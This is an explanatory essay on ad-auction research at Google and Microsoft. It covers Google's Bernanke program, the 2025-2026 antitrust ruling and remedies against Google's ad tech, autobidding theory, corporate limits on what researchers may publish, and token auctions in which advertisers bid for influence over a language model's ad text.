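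Exchanges still vary their fees. AdExchanger's *Dynamic Take Rates Are A Market-Wide Squeeze Disguised As Innovation* reports that Google has done so for years under the name "Average Revenue Share", and that a rival, Index Exchange, now advertises its own version.

### Project Bernanke

Pal and Lin also refer to Bernanke, a program that Google was already running on the AdWords side. In one of their examples, AdWords charges an advertiser $6 for an ad and turns that into a bid of $12. AdX nominally keeps about 17% of the bid and the publisher receives $10, so Google as a whole loses $4.

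A company might do this to win auctions it would otherwise lose, if it could recover the money elsewhere. In a separate lawsuit, Texas and other states alleged that Google recovered it by lowering the price in auctions AdWords was going to win anyway. AdWords normally sent its two highest bids to AdX. Suppose these are $10 and $8, and the best bid from anyone else is $5. Ignoring fees, the publisher should get $8. If AdWords withholds the $8 bid, the price on AdX drops to $5. AdWords can still charge its advertiser $8, leaving $3 to overbid in other auctions.

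Withholding a second bid isn't obviously wrong, since a buying tool that holds an auction among its own customers and sends only the winner to the exchange has the same effect on the price. Google's position was unusual because it also ran the exchange and the publishers' software. Publishers who thought they were selling in an ordinary second-price auction had little reason to set a high minimum price, but they would have had good reason to if they had known the second bid might be withheld. In its reply to the states, Google acknowledged that the program existed and that it had not told publishers the details, but denied doing anything improper.

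The $6 example comes from Google's engineers, but the account of where the money came from is the states' allegation. Pal and Lin don't say who designed Bernanke, so nothing here supports crediting it to Google's auction theorists.

### The 2025 ruling and the remedies

On April 17, 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in the Justice Department's case that Google had illegally monopolized two markets, one for publishers' ad software and one for ad exchanges, and had unlawfully tied DFP to AdX. She rejected a third claim, about the tools that advertisers use. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, lists three of the policies that strengthened the monopoly:

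- First Look gave AdX the chance to buy an ad space before rival exchanges could bid.
- Last Look let AdX see the best rival offer before it had to beat it.
- Unified Pricing Rules stopped publishers from setting a higher minimum price for AdX than for other exchanges.

Neither Bernanke nor dynamic revenue sharing is on that list. The design document was a government exhibit, which is evidence, not a finding that the plan was illegal. But a flexible fee is more useful to an exchange that has Last Look. If the $1.70 in the example is a rival exchange's offer, AdX can use Last Look to see it, then cut its fee to 15% and win a sale it would lose with a fixed 20% fee.

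The ruling also bears on Balseiro and colleagues' explanation of why exchanges promise a fixed share. They describe ad exchanges as "a highly competitive environment" in which publishers will switch away from an exchange that takes too much. Judge Brinkema found that AdX had monopoly power, and that publishers who wanted Google's advertisers had to deal with it. The theorems hold for any cap on the exchange's share, with or without this competition, but the case that publishers benefit depends partly on whether a publisher who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere.

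Google argued at trial that the government had defined the markets too narrowly by leaving out competition from social media and apps, and that the law didn't require it to share its technology with rivals. After the ruling, Google said it would appeal and that publishers choose its tools because they are simple, affordable and effective.

The government wanted Google to sell AdX and eventually DFP. On September 2, 2026, Judge Brinkema ordered changes to the system but did not order a breakup, as ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026) reported. According to Montoya, the judge thought a sale would be too complex and noted that the government had no buyer lined up. She also considered that AI might disrupt display advertising anyway.

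Under the remedies, publishers who use DFP can reach AdWords advertisers without going through AdX, and DFP must give other exchanges the same real-time data that it gives AdX. A monitor will supervise this for six years, not the fifteen the government requested. According to Rijo (2026), in *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*, the judge also set a 30-day deadline for the final judgment and refused to make Google release the code that decides DFP's auctions. Outsiders will therefore depend on the monitor to learn how the auctions work. The European Commission, by contrast, took the view that only selling part of the business would solve the problem caused by the same conduct, according to Constantin (2026), in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*.

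The order bars AdWords from steering bids towards AdX and DFP unless it does so to meet an advertiser's instructions about return on investment. This exception will be hard to police because advertisers mostly give such instructions to software, which then decides where the money goes.

### Autobidding

An advertiser who uses an autobidder sets a goal and limits instead of picking a bid for each keyword. For example, the advertiser might ask for as many sales as possible within a budget of $1,000 a day, with at least $4 of sales for every dollar spent. The software then bids in thousands of auctions for the advertiser. This was an early and very large-scale case of people delegating purchases to a program they couldn't easily check.

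Three Google researchers, Gagan Aggarwal, Ashwinkumar Badanidiyuru and Aranyak Mehta, wrote the founding paper, *Autobidding with Constraints*, in 2019. *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2025) credits them with the first formal model, and *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (2024) surveys the work that followed, on bidding algorithms, equilibria, efficiency and how to design auctions that maximize revenue. The model is easiest to follow if one measures value by the most that the advertiser's target allows it to spend. With a target of $4 in sales per dollar, a $100 sale has a value of $25. The autobidder then maximizes the total value of the ads it wins, subject to two limits:

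total spending ≤ total value, and total spending ≤ budget.

The solution has a simple form. Let *λ* be how much extra value the autobidder could win if the return target were slightly looser, per dollar of slack, and let *β* be the same for the budget. An ad with value *v* and price *p* is worth buying when what it adds outweighs what it uses up:

*v* + *λ*(*v* − *p*) − *βp* ≥ 0, or *p* ≤ *v*(1 + *λ*)/(*λ* + *β*).

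In a second-price auction, the autobidder can buy exactly these ads by multiplying every value by the same number, (1 + *λ*)/(*λ* + *β*), and bidding the result. So it has only one number to adjust, however many auctions there are.

When the budget isn't a constraint, *β* is zero and the multiplier is greater than one, so the autobidder bids more than the ads are worth. If it gets an ad worth $10 for $4, it can put the $6 difference toward another ad worth $10, paying up to $16 for it without missing the target. An advertiser trying to maximize profit would never buy the second ad, but the autobidder does because it is set to maximize sales at an acceptable average return.

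This makes the outcome less efficient. Suppose one ad space is worth $100 to a hotel and nothing to anyone else, and another is worth $1 to the hotel and $100 to an airline. The hotel's autobidder multiplies its values by 101, so it wins the first space for nothing and bids $101 for the second. The airline's target doesn't allow it to pay $101 for something worth $100, so it bids $100 and loses. The hotel pays $100 in total for ads worth $101, and both autobidders are doing as well as their instructions allow. Total welfare is $101, but it would have been $200 if the airline had won the second space.

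It can't get much worse than that. For truthful auctions, welfare in equilibrium is always at least half of the maximum, a result that *Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints* (2023) credits to the 2019 paper and to later work. The argument for second-price auctions without budgets is short:

1. Compare the equilibrium with the best possible allocation, and divide the ad spaces into those that went to the right advertiser and those that went to the wrong one.
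2. The spaces that went to the right advertiser contribute their full value to welfare, so the best allocation can't get more than the equilibrium's total welfare from them.
3. For each of the others, the right advertiser bid at least its own value and lost. The winner therefore paid at least that value.
4. No advertiser spends more than the value it wins, so all these payments together are at most total welfare. The best allocation can't get more than that from the misallocated spaces either.
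5. Adding the two groups, the best allocation is worth at most twice the equilibrium.

When advertisers have budgets, the same guarantee applies to liquid welfare, which counts each advertiser's value only up to what it can afford to pay. The benchmark can be much higher if it allows an ad space to be split among advertisers. Suppose ten advertisers have $1 each, and one ad space is worth $10 to each of them. Giving the space to one advertiser counts for $1, but splitting it ten ways counts for $10. *Efficiency of Non-Truthful Auctions in Auto-bidding with Budget Constraints* (2023) proves that the ratio between the two benchmarks can be as large as the number of bidders. The difference matters less when each auction is tiny compared with the budgets, as it usually is in online advertising.

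Microsoft's researchers also worked on autobidding. Brendan Lucier, of the Economics and Computation group, co-wrote *Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints*. Finding an equilibrium among autobidders is in general so hard that no known method does it quickly, and real autobidders may never reach one. Lucier and his co-authors designed a bidding algorithm that achieves the half-of-maximum guarantee when all the bidders use it, even if their bids never settle. The two groups may have shared this interest because both companies sold ads this way, because the problem was new and made researchers curious, or both.

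In these models, the autobidder follows the advertiser's instructions, but those instructions may not match what the advertiser wants. An advertiser that wants the most profit may ask for the most sales at a given return because that is the option on the screen. An advertiser might also give the autobidder a false budget or target to get a better result. *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* studies this misreporting when one set of instructions can lead to several equilibria, so the advertiser doesn't know what it would gain by misreporting.

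Another problem is that the company selling the ads usually provides the autobidder. It could make the software spend a little more freely than the advertiser would like, or favour its own exchange, and still meet the stated target. The half-of-maximum theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the total value of the ads, not how advertisers and the platform divide it.

### Working out what Bing's advertisers wanted

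Microsoft needed to know advertisers' values to predict the effects of changing Bing's auction rules, but it could see only their bids. Because Bing's GSP auctions weren't truthful, it couldn't assume the two were the same. Economists usually infer values by assuming that bids are in equilibrium, which is a strong assumption when advertisers change their bids constantly and some are still learning how the auction works.

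In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) made a weaker assumption, only that advertisers learn well enough to end up with little regret. This means that, in hindsight, no single fixed bid would have done much better than the bids they made. Vasilis Syrgkanis worked at Microsoft Research, and Nekipelov and Tardos were university professors.

Suppose an advertiser's bids over a week brought 100 clicks for $60. Bing can rerun the week's auctions and work out what other bids would have brought:

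| Bid | Clicks | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| What the advertiser did | 100 | $60 |
| $2 throughout | 150 | $150 |
| $0.50 throughout | 60 | $24 |

Let *v* be the value of a click. If the advertiser has no regret about not bidding $2, then 100*v* − 60 ≥ 150*v* − 150, so *v* is at most $1.80. If it has no regret about not bidding $0.50, then 100*v* − 60 ≥ 60*v* − 24, so *v* is at least $0.90. The value lies somewhere in between, and further comparisons would narrow the range. In general, for every alternative bid and an allowed regret of *ε*,

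*v* × (extra clicks) ≤ extra cost + *ε*.

Allowing $10 of regret for the week widens the range to $0.65–$2.00. The method therefore produces a set of possible pairs of value and regret. An advertiser with a large minimum regret is either learning badly or pursuing a goal the model leaves out.

Replaying old bids works for measuring regret because regret compares an advertiser's bids with the alternatives while holding everyone else's bids fixed. Replaying them is misleading when the auction rules change. The method requires detailed auction records, which in this case only Microsoft had. Nekipelov and colleagues applied it to data from Microsoft's search ad system.

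Later tests supported their approach. According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), Nisan and Noti in 2017 produced a single estimate of each value by assuming that values which imply less regret are more likely. This method predicted better than classical models in experiments with human subjects. In 2021 Noti and Syrgkanis used these ideas to predict bids in online ad auctions, and they forecast the effects of changes, such as in the supply of ad space, better than standard econometrics did.

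*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* also extends the method to help regulators tell from data whether pricing algorithms are colluding. This is harder than the Bing problem in one respect, because a seller's records show only what happened at the prices it charged, while Bing could calculate what any other bid would have earned. The test also uses a stricter kind of regret, based on whether the algorithm would have done better by replacing one particular price with another every time it charged the first.

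## 2012–2026: What the companies let researchers publish and what they rewarded

A company can filter what its researchers publish by refusing permission, by rewarding other work, or by withholding the data that outsiders would need to check a result. Refusals sometimes become public because people resign over them or talk to reporters. The effect of rewards is harder to trace because researchers don't announce that they skipped a paper that wouldn't have helped them get promoted. The evidence about data is direct for the auction researchers at Microsoft and Google, because it is in their own papers. Most of the evidence about refusals comes from other teams at Google, and the evidence about rewards is largely job notices and remarks by staff.

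### Microsoft's promise of open publication

Microsoft Research's written open access policy commits it to spreading its work "as widely as possible". Researchers may sign a publisher's standard agreement on Microsoft's behalf and transfer a paper's copyright, but no other rights. They also agree to supply a copy for a public online repository. Techdirt's *Microsoft Goes Open Access; When Will It Go Open Source?* (2014) welcomed the policy in January 2014, when it was new. In its announcement, Microsoft Research linked the policy to a remark by Peter Lee, then its head, who had listed "open publication of all research results" among the motives for basic research at the company.

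The policy doesn't go as far as Lee did. It covers copyright and copies, not who at Microsoft must approve a paper before submission or on what grounds they can refuse. It also leaves any patent with Microsoft. In most countries an inventor has to apply for a patent before publishing the invention, so a company that wants patents has a reason to read papers first, even if it is happy to publish them all. Microsoft has also written that researchers at its lab in Cambridge, England, publish freely and don't have to deliver market-ready products, but that is self-promotion and concerns a different lab.

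Hiring is better evidence. Microsoft advertised for postdocs in the Economics and Computation group through JOE, the job list that economics departments use, with a deadline of November 30, 2025. It also takes doctoral students for 12-week internships and asks them for a letter from their academic adviser and, ideally, one or two publications. The only preferred qualification in its internship notice for summer 2026 is a demonstrated ability to do original research. Neither notice offers a joint post with a university. Both recruit people who stay for a summer or a few years and then often apply for university jobs, for which they need papers in their own names. A lab that regularly blocked papers would find it hard to recruit them.

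No public account describes Microsoft blocking a paper by one of its economists. That is weak evidence that it never happened, because an economist whose paper was blocked would have little reason to publicize it while still working there.

### Google's reviews from 2020 to 2023

Google made a similar promise. In 2020 its website described its scientists' freedom as "substantial". Outsiders know more about what happened in practice at Google than at Microsoft, because Google employees have repeatedly given reporters internal documents and accounts of meetings. Some of the contrast between the two companies may therefore come from differences in how much their employees disclosed.

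The best-known dispute involved Timnit Gebru, who led a 12-person AI ethics team at Google with Margaret Mitchell. Gebru left in December 2020 after questioning an order not to publish a paper. The paper argued that AI that imitates human language could disadvantage marginalized groups. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google said it accepted her resignation and made it take effect sooner. Jeff Dean, the senior vice president who ran Google's AI research, said the paper dwelled on potential harms without discussing efforts to address them.

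Later that month Reuters reported on a wider policy, in an investigation that also ran as Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). Google already checked papers for problems such as trade secrets. Around June 2020 it added a review for "sensitive topics", which asked researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before they even started on a listed topic. The list had dozens of entries, including bias in Google's own services, location data, self-driving vehicles, and systems that recommend or personalize web content. Reuters could not determine whether Gebru's paper went through this review, but it did learn how three other papers changed:

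| Subject of the paper | Draft | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that recommend content | They can promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarization; YouTube is an example | They can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content; no mention of Google products |
| Understanding a foreign language | Google Translate was making mistakes | The authors used Google Translate, and fixed inaccurate translations |
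| Personal and copyrighted text that AI models repeat | This could infringe copyright or violate European privacy law | The finding is still there, but the legal risks are gone |

All three papers came out, and the last one still includes its main result. The change to the first paper was more serious, because it turned a list of harms into a list of benefits. A senior manager had told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but also not to hide from the real challenges. Mitchell said that if Google stopped researchers from publishing sound work for reasons other than peer review, it had a serious censorship problem. Dean said Google was improving its review process, because too many checks can become cumbersome.

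The policy pages addressed research staff in general, so they presumably covered the auction theorists too. Reuters didn't name ad auctions among the topics, but an ad system personalizes web content, so a paper on how Google picks ads might well have fallen under one of them. There is no public account of a reviewer changing a paper by the Market Algorithms group.

Auction researchers at Google were also getting permission to publish, and leaving out product names, well before 2020. In 2005 Varian thanked a Google executive for permission to publish, and in 2017 Balseiro and colleagues referred only to "a major ad exchange".

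In February 2023, Dean announced a rule that applied more directly to the auction group. According to the Washington Post's *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* (2023), he told a quarterly meeting of Google's research division that it would share papers only after turning the work into products. He said OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers.

Some employees were pleased and posted upbeat emoji during the live stream. Others left because of the restrictions. Brian Kihoon Lee, who had been laid off from Google's Brain team that January, wrote in a blog post that publishing helps the whole field grow, but that in "wartime" a company also has to consider how fast its competitors' share is growing. The restrictions affected language-model researchers most. One former researcher said that getting approval to publish could require repeated, intense reviews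 with senior staff.

Google doesn't seem to have applied Dean's rule literally to theorists. Doing so would have stopped most theory, because few theorems become products. Renato Paes Leme, for example, has published work on auctions in which language models take part, a topic researchers mostly took up after ChatGPT. Managers also had less to fear from such papers, because a proof about auctions gives OpenAI little help in training a better chatbot, and autobidding was already a product.

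### DeepMind's rules and Google Research

In April 2023 Google moved the Brain team out of Google Research and merged it with DeepMind (Alba and Love, 2023). Market Algorithms stayed in Google Research. Google Research and DeepMind were still separate a year later, when Goldman (2024) described Dean as chief scientist of both.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. Its sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months for publication, and authors often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that other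 papers could not be published at all.

Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that DeepMind held back work showing Google's models performing worse and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. The work on OpenAI suggests that Google wasn't only suppressing research that made it look bad. It may also have wanted to avoid a public fight in which OpenAI's researchers exposed weaknesses in Google's models.

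These accounts describe rules at DeepMind, and none describes the same rules applying at Google Research. A paper on autobidding written entirely within Google Research probably wouldn't need DeepMind's approval. An auction theorist might still be subject to the rules, for instance when writing a paper with DeepMind colleagues. Mirrokni, who co-leads the work on Gemini's data, is the most likely to have been.

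In August 2026 Google moved its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to its global affairs department. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* describes fears that the team would lose access and independence.

In November, staff at DeepMind's London lab protested against contract clauses that forbid them to disparage the company. Dozens of employees joined an internal discussion about the clauses, according to Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026). One of them thought the clauses were meant to intimidate people, whether or not Google could enforce them. International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) describes the dispute as being about whether researchers can explain potential harms without fearing consequences from their employer. Google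 replied that it doesn't apply the restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts of new hires, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). The researchers want the old contracts changed too.

It isn't clear whether anyone in Market Algorithms has signed such a clause. If they have, their silence about blocked papers would be even weaker evidence that none were blocked.

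### What a theorist gets credit for

A theorist's reputation outside the company rests mostly on papers. The ACM Conference on Economics and Computation is the field's main annual meeting, and the Web Conference covers online systems more broadly. Both select papers by peer review, and computer scientists value them much as economists value journals. Nekipelov and colleagues presented their study of Bing's advertisers at the ACM conference in 2015. For postdocs and interns, who will soon need jobs elsewhere, such papers probably matter more than any product work.

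Permanent staff also have to satisfy their employer. When Microsoft opened its New York lab in 2012, Pennock told Knies that he looked forward to "great product impact within the company" as well as great research. John Langford, another of the lab's founders, said it was always fun to have deployed systems to brag about. Google's notice for a Market Algorithms scientist asked for both papers and product work. Patents and released code may count too. The companies' promotion criteria are internal, so outsiders can only guess how much a paper counts compared with a product launch.

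The work on exchange fees illustrates how credit might steer researchers even when no topic is banned. Max Lin got a product plan and then a conference paper out of it. A study of how much publishers lose when the exchange recovers its fee in other auctions might have made an equally good paper, but no product team would have launched it. A researcher with time for only one project would notice the difference. This is an inference from the incentives, and universities have a similar problem. A careful audit that finds an auction working as expected would be useful, but it probably wouldn't get into a top conference or earn anyone tenure.

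The most detailed first-hand account of what Microsoft rewards comes from outside the economics group, in Langford's *The End of AI Frontiers* (2026). He writes that he helped set up the AI Frontiers lab within Microsoft Research in 2023 because he thought a lone researcher with a clever idea could no longer compete with better-supported organizations, or build strong enough comparisons to show that the idea worked. The lab grew to about 50 people and worked mostly on agents. Its projects included AutoGen, software for coordinating several agents, and Fara, an agent that operates a computer. Members of the economics group worked with the lab on a simulated market of AI agents, whose code Microsoft released in 2025.

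In early September 2026, Microsoft moved AI Frontiers out of Microsoft Research and into Microsoft AI, a much larger division. Langford, who had praised Microsoft's support for basic research when he joined, left the company. He described the division's core philosophy as "scaling, and aggressively not research", but conceded that bigger models make better predictions and that a business can forecast the returns to scaling far more easily than the returns to research.

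O'Shei's *Closing AI Frontiers shows raw scale replacing research* (2026) concludes from Langford's post that exploratory work in a company can't survive without a clear path to a product. But Microsoft's page for the lab says it will continue its research on agents and models in its new home, under the same director, Ece Kamar, according to EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026). So O'Shei's claim that Microsoft "dissolved" the lab may go too far, and Langford, who left over the move, isn't a neutral witness. Peter Lee is also leaving Microsoft, according to Stiffler's *Microsoft executives Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Science, and EVP Ryan Roslansky* (October 1, 2026), but nothing connects his departure with this dispute.

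The economists were still part of Microsoft Research that September. They are less exposed to an argument about scaling, because proving a theorem about auctions takes very little computing power. Langford says a shortage of computing power was often a severe bottleneck for AI Frontiers. But experiments on markets of language-model agents need computing time and engineers as well as economists, and the lab that had helped with them now answers to managers outside Microsoft Research. If those managers lose interest, then even without a ban on experiments, the economists could end up running fewer of them and doing more theory.

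### What outsiders cannot check

Anyone with the right training can check Balseiro and colleagues' formulas for exchange fees by working through the proofs. But to check how much those formulas would raise profits, they would need the bids the researchers used, and the paper doesn't identify the exchange. The estimates of what Bing's advertisers valued also can't be checked without the underlying data.

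The numbers may still be right. Advertisers would object if Google or Microsoft published their bids, and competitors would want them. But a reviewer can only ask the authors whether a result depends on the choice of days or publishers.

Secrecy about the auction rules makes things worse, because even a careful outside economist could get the wrong answer. Before the lawsuits, an economist with a publisher's own sales records would reasonably have analysed AdX as an ordinary second-price auction, not knowing that programs like Bernanke affected the prices.

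University co-authors, such as Nekipelov and Tardos on the Bing study, help somewhat because they have their own reputations to protect. But the company decides which professors get access to its data and for which questions, and a professor who wants more data next year has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

Simulated markets avoid the problem of private data. Anyone can rerun the market of AI agents that Microsoft released and change its assumptions. But the results come from a market that Microsoft's researchers made up, and an outsider would again need a company's records to learn how closely real markets resemble it.

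## 2023–2026: Google's auctions for influence over what a language model writes

A search engine can auction separate ad slots on a results page, but a chatbot answers in a single piece of text. If several advertisers want to influence that text, the company running the chatbot has to decide how much influence each advertiser gets and how much each one pays. Google's auction researchers began publishing auction designs for this in 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release.

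The best known is the token auction, which Dütting, Mirrokni, Paes Leme, Xu and Zuo (2023) proposed in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*. All five worked at Google Research, Xu as a visitor from the University of Chicago. Duetting and Zuo (2025) later summarized the work in a blog post with the same title. They write that the paper won the best paper award at the 2024 Web Conference, and add in a footnote that their examples don't announce any change to Google Ads.

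### A joint ad for an airline and a hotel

Dütting and colleagues imagine an airline and a hotel that both want to advertise to people interested in Hawaii. In an ordinary auction, the higher bidder would fill the space with its own ad. But a language model can write one ad for both, inviting the reader to fly with the airline and stay at the hotel. The auction must then determine how prominently the ad features each of them.

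A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software draws one at random, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In the token auction, each advertiser supplies its own language model and a single bid. For every token, the auction goes through three steps:

1. It gets the next-token probabilities from each advertiser's model.
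2. It combines them, giving more weight to higher bids.
3. It draws a token from the combined probabilities, adds it to the shared text and charges the advertisers.

The models represent the advertisers' preferences. Auction theorists usually assume that a bidder can put a value on every outcome, but no hotel could do that for every possible ad. It could instead supply a model that tends to write ads it likes, and use its bid to express how much it cares about the result.

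Suppose the next token will be either "Fly" or "Stay". The airline's model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the hotel's model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The airline bids 3 cents and the hotel bids 1 cent. The simplest way to combine the models is a linear rule, which averages their probabilities, weighted by the bids. "Fly" gets (3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2)/4 = 0.65, and "Stay" gets 0.35.

Before they can say whether a higher bid helps an advertiser, the researchers need to know which probabilities it would prefer. If its model gives two tokens 0.6 and 0.4, it isn't obvious whether the advertiser would rather have (0.5, 0.5) or (0.8, 0.2). The former is closer, but the latter has more of the token that the model favours. The authors leave such cases open. They assume only that (0.7, 0.3) is better than (0.8, 0.2), because it is off in the same direction by less. They call these robust preferences.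 If *p*(*t*) is the probability that the advertiser's model gives to token *t*, the advertiser prefers *q* to *q*′ when, for every token,

|*q*(*t*) − *p*(*t*)| ≤ |*q*′(*t*) − *p*(*t*)|

and *q*(*t*) and *q*′(*t*) lie on the same side of *p*(*t*).

A rule for combining models is monotone if a higher bid never gives an advertiser a worse result in this sense. The linear rule is monotone because, as the airline raises its bid, the probability of each token moves steadily towards the airline's own probability for that token and never overshoots it.

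Dütting and colleagues also prove that, after relabelling the bids, any auction that meets two seemingly weaker requirements is equivalent to one with a monotone rule. The first is that an advertiser pays more exactly when it gets a better result. The second is that if one bid does better than another against some rivals, it doesn't do worse against others.

### A second price for each token

In a second-price auction, the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. That price is harder to define when bids only change the odds of each outcome. The researchers fix the random draw first, then work out what each possible bid would have produced.

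Hold the hotel's bid at 1 cent. If the airline bids *b*, the probability of "Fly" is

*q*(*b*) = (0.8*b* + 0.2)/(*b* + 1) = 0.2 + 0.6*b*/(*b* + 1).

The auction draws a number *r* between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and writes "Fly" if *r* is no more than *q*(*b*). When the airline bids 3 cents, there are four cases:

| Random number *r* | Token | The airline pays |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.20 | "Fly", even if the airline bids nothing | Nothing |
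| 0.20 to 0.65 | "Fly", because of the airline's bid | The lowest bid that would have been enough |
| 0.65 to 0.80 | "Stay", though a higher bid would have changed it | Nothing |
| Above 0.80 | "Stay", whatever the airline bids | Nothing |

If *r* is 0.5, for example, a bid of 1 cent would have been just enough, so the airline pays 1 cent. For any *r*, raising the bid changes the token at most once, from one that the airline would otherwise get too often to one that it would get too rarely. The paper calls this stable sampling and proves that it is possible for every monotone rule and any number of tokens.

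To find the average payment, consider any bid *y* below 3 cents. It counts towards the price in exactly those draws where 3 cents is enough and *y* isn't, which happen with probability *q*(3) − *q*(*y*). Adding these up for all *y* from 0 to 3 gives

∫₀³ [*q*(3) − *q*(*y*)] d*y* = 0.6 × ∫₀³ [3/4 − *y*/(*y* + 1)] d*y* = 0.6 × (ln 4 − 0.75) ≈ 0.38 cents.

The same calculation for the hotel gives about 0.07 cents. This method follows the paper's proof, but the formula the proof is meant to prove appears with its sign reversed. Taken literally, that formula would have the auction pay the airline 0.38 cents.

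If "Fly" is worth exactly 3 cents more to the airline than "Stay", bidding 3 cents is best whatever *r* turns out to be, for the same reason as in a second-price auction. With robust preferences alone, the auction can guarantee only that an advertiser who pays more gets a result closer to its model's output.

Dütting and colleagues give an example with two advertisers and four tokens in which no sampling procedure is stable for both at once. The auction therefore can't always use one random number to work out what each advertiser would have got with a different bid, though it can still charge the right amounts on average.

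### Why the log-linear rule fails

Another way to combine the models is to average the logarithms of their probabilities, weighted by the bids, and then rescale so that the results add up to one. With equal bids, this amounts to multiplying the two probabilities and taking the square root. Dütting and colleagues show what goes wrong with two advertisers, A and B, and three tokens:

| Token | A's model | B's model | Log-linear result, equal bids |
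|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22 |

Both models give token 1 a probability of 0.5, but its final probability is 0.56. Multiplication lowers the probability of any token to which one of the models gives a low probability, and token 1 gains what tokens 2 and 3 lose.

If A bids nothing, the result is B's model, which gives token 1 a probability of 0.5. As A raises its bid to match B's, the probability rises to 0.56, moving away from the probability A's model assigns. As A bids still more, the probability falls back towards 0.5. The rule is therefore not monotone, and stable sampling doesn't work, because it requires each token's probability to move in only one direction as the bid rises. Under the linear rule, token 1 would stay at 0.5 throughout.

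A might still prefer the result of the higher bid, since the probabilities of tokens 2 and 3 both moved closer to what it wants. The log-linear rule fails a strict standard under which raising a bid may not move any token's probability further from what the bidder wants. The paper still calls the rule a reasonable choice for advertisers whose preferences match the measure of distance it is based on.

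### How far the assumptions hold

In this auction model, advertisers can lie about their bids but not about their language models. Duetting and Zuo consider this assumption realistic because a language model encodes preferences in a way that isn't obvious. They also call it implausible that an advertiser could get a better text by manipulating token probabilities, though they don't test this.

In the two-token example, the airline can easily manipulate the linear rule by submitting a model that always writes "Fly" while still bidding 3 cents. The rule then gives "Fly" a probability of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.8, the same as in the airline's real model, and the airline pays 0.51 cents. The airline could also use the exaggerated model to save money. If it cut its bid to about 1.29 cents, "Fly" would get the same 0.65 probability as under honest reporting, and the airline would pay 0.21 cents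 instead of 0.38.

Real texts have many more tokens to choose from, and a distorted choice early on could spoil the rest of the sentence. But an advertiser wouldn't have to plan its distortions token by token. It could lower its language model's temperature, a standard setting, which would exaggerate the model's preference for likely tokens throughout the text. Whether this would benefit the advertiser over a whole ad is an empirical question.

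The other large assumption is that preferences over single tokens can represent preferences over texts. Dütting and colleagues admit that this looks odd, since advertisers care about the finished ad. They argue that existing language models don't plan ahead either, and that a model condenses complicated preferences over whole texts into probabilities for the next token. They repeated the argument two years later in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models (Extended Abstract)*. By then, developers were training models to reason at length before answering.

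This defence has some merit, since a good model gives a token a high probability partly because good texts tend to continue that way. But the probabilities don't measure how much the choice of token matters to the advertiser. The hotel might be just as pleased with an ad that begins "Fly" and goes on to promote the hotel as with one that begins "Stay", in which case it gains nothing by paying for "Stay". It might also pay to replace "enjoy" with "experience". If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 in both cases, the auction charges the same for a trivial choice of words as for one that decides whether the ad mentions the hotel.

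Nobody in the auction represents the reader. The authors derive their rules by minimizing a total loss,

loss = Σ *b*ᵢ × (distance between advertiser *i*'s probabilities and the final ones),

and the sum covers only the bidders. Readers benefit if the advertisers' models happen to write useful ads.

For a demonstration, the researchers used a version of Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, that gave them access to its token probabilities, and had it write ads for two made-up firms, Alpha Airlines and Beta Resort. As they shifted the bids from the airline to the resort, the ads mentioned only the airline at first, then both firms, then only the resort. Under the linear rule, joint ads appeared when the airline's share of the total bids was between 40% and 75%, and under the log-linear rule only between 45% and 50%. The model's instructions contained no prices or discounts, but one ad offered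 a week at the resort for $1,000, and others offered 20% off flights. When the researchers used two competing brands, Gamma Hotel and Beta Resort, the linear rule produced ads for a "Gamma Resort" and a "Beta Hotel". They expected more specialized training to fix the mixed-up names.

A platform could represent the reader by adding its own model, with a fixed weight, that writes for the reader's benefit. If that model had a weight of 4 and gave "Fly" and "Stay" equal probabilities, the probability of "Fly" would fall from 0.65 to 0.575. The linear rule would still be monotone, and the payments would still work.

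### The link to training from human feedback

Dütting and colleagues compare their auction to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of making chatbots more helpful and less harmful. People rate a model's answers, and the developer turns the ratings into a reward. It then trains the model to earn more reward without moving too far from its earlier version. The best new probability for each token is proportional to

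old probability × *e*^(reward/*β*),

where *β* determines how strongly the training holds the model back.

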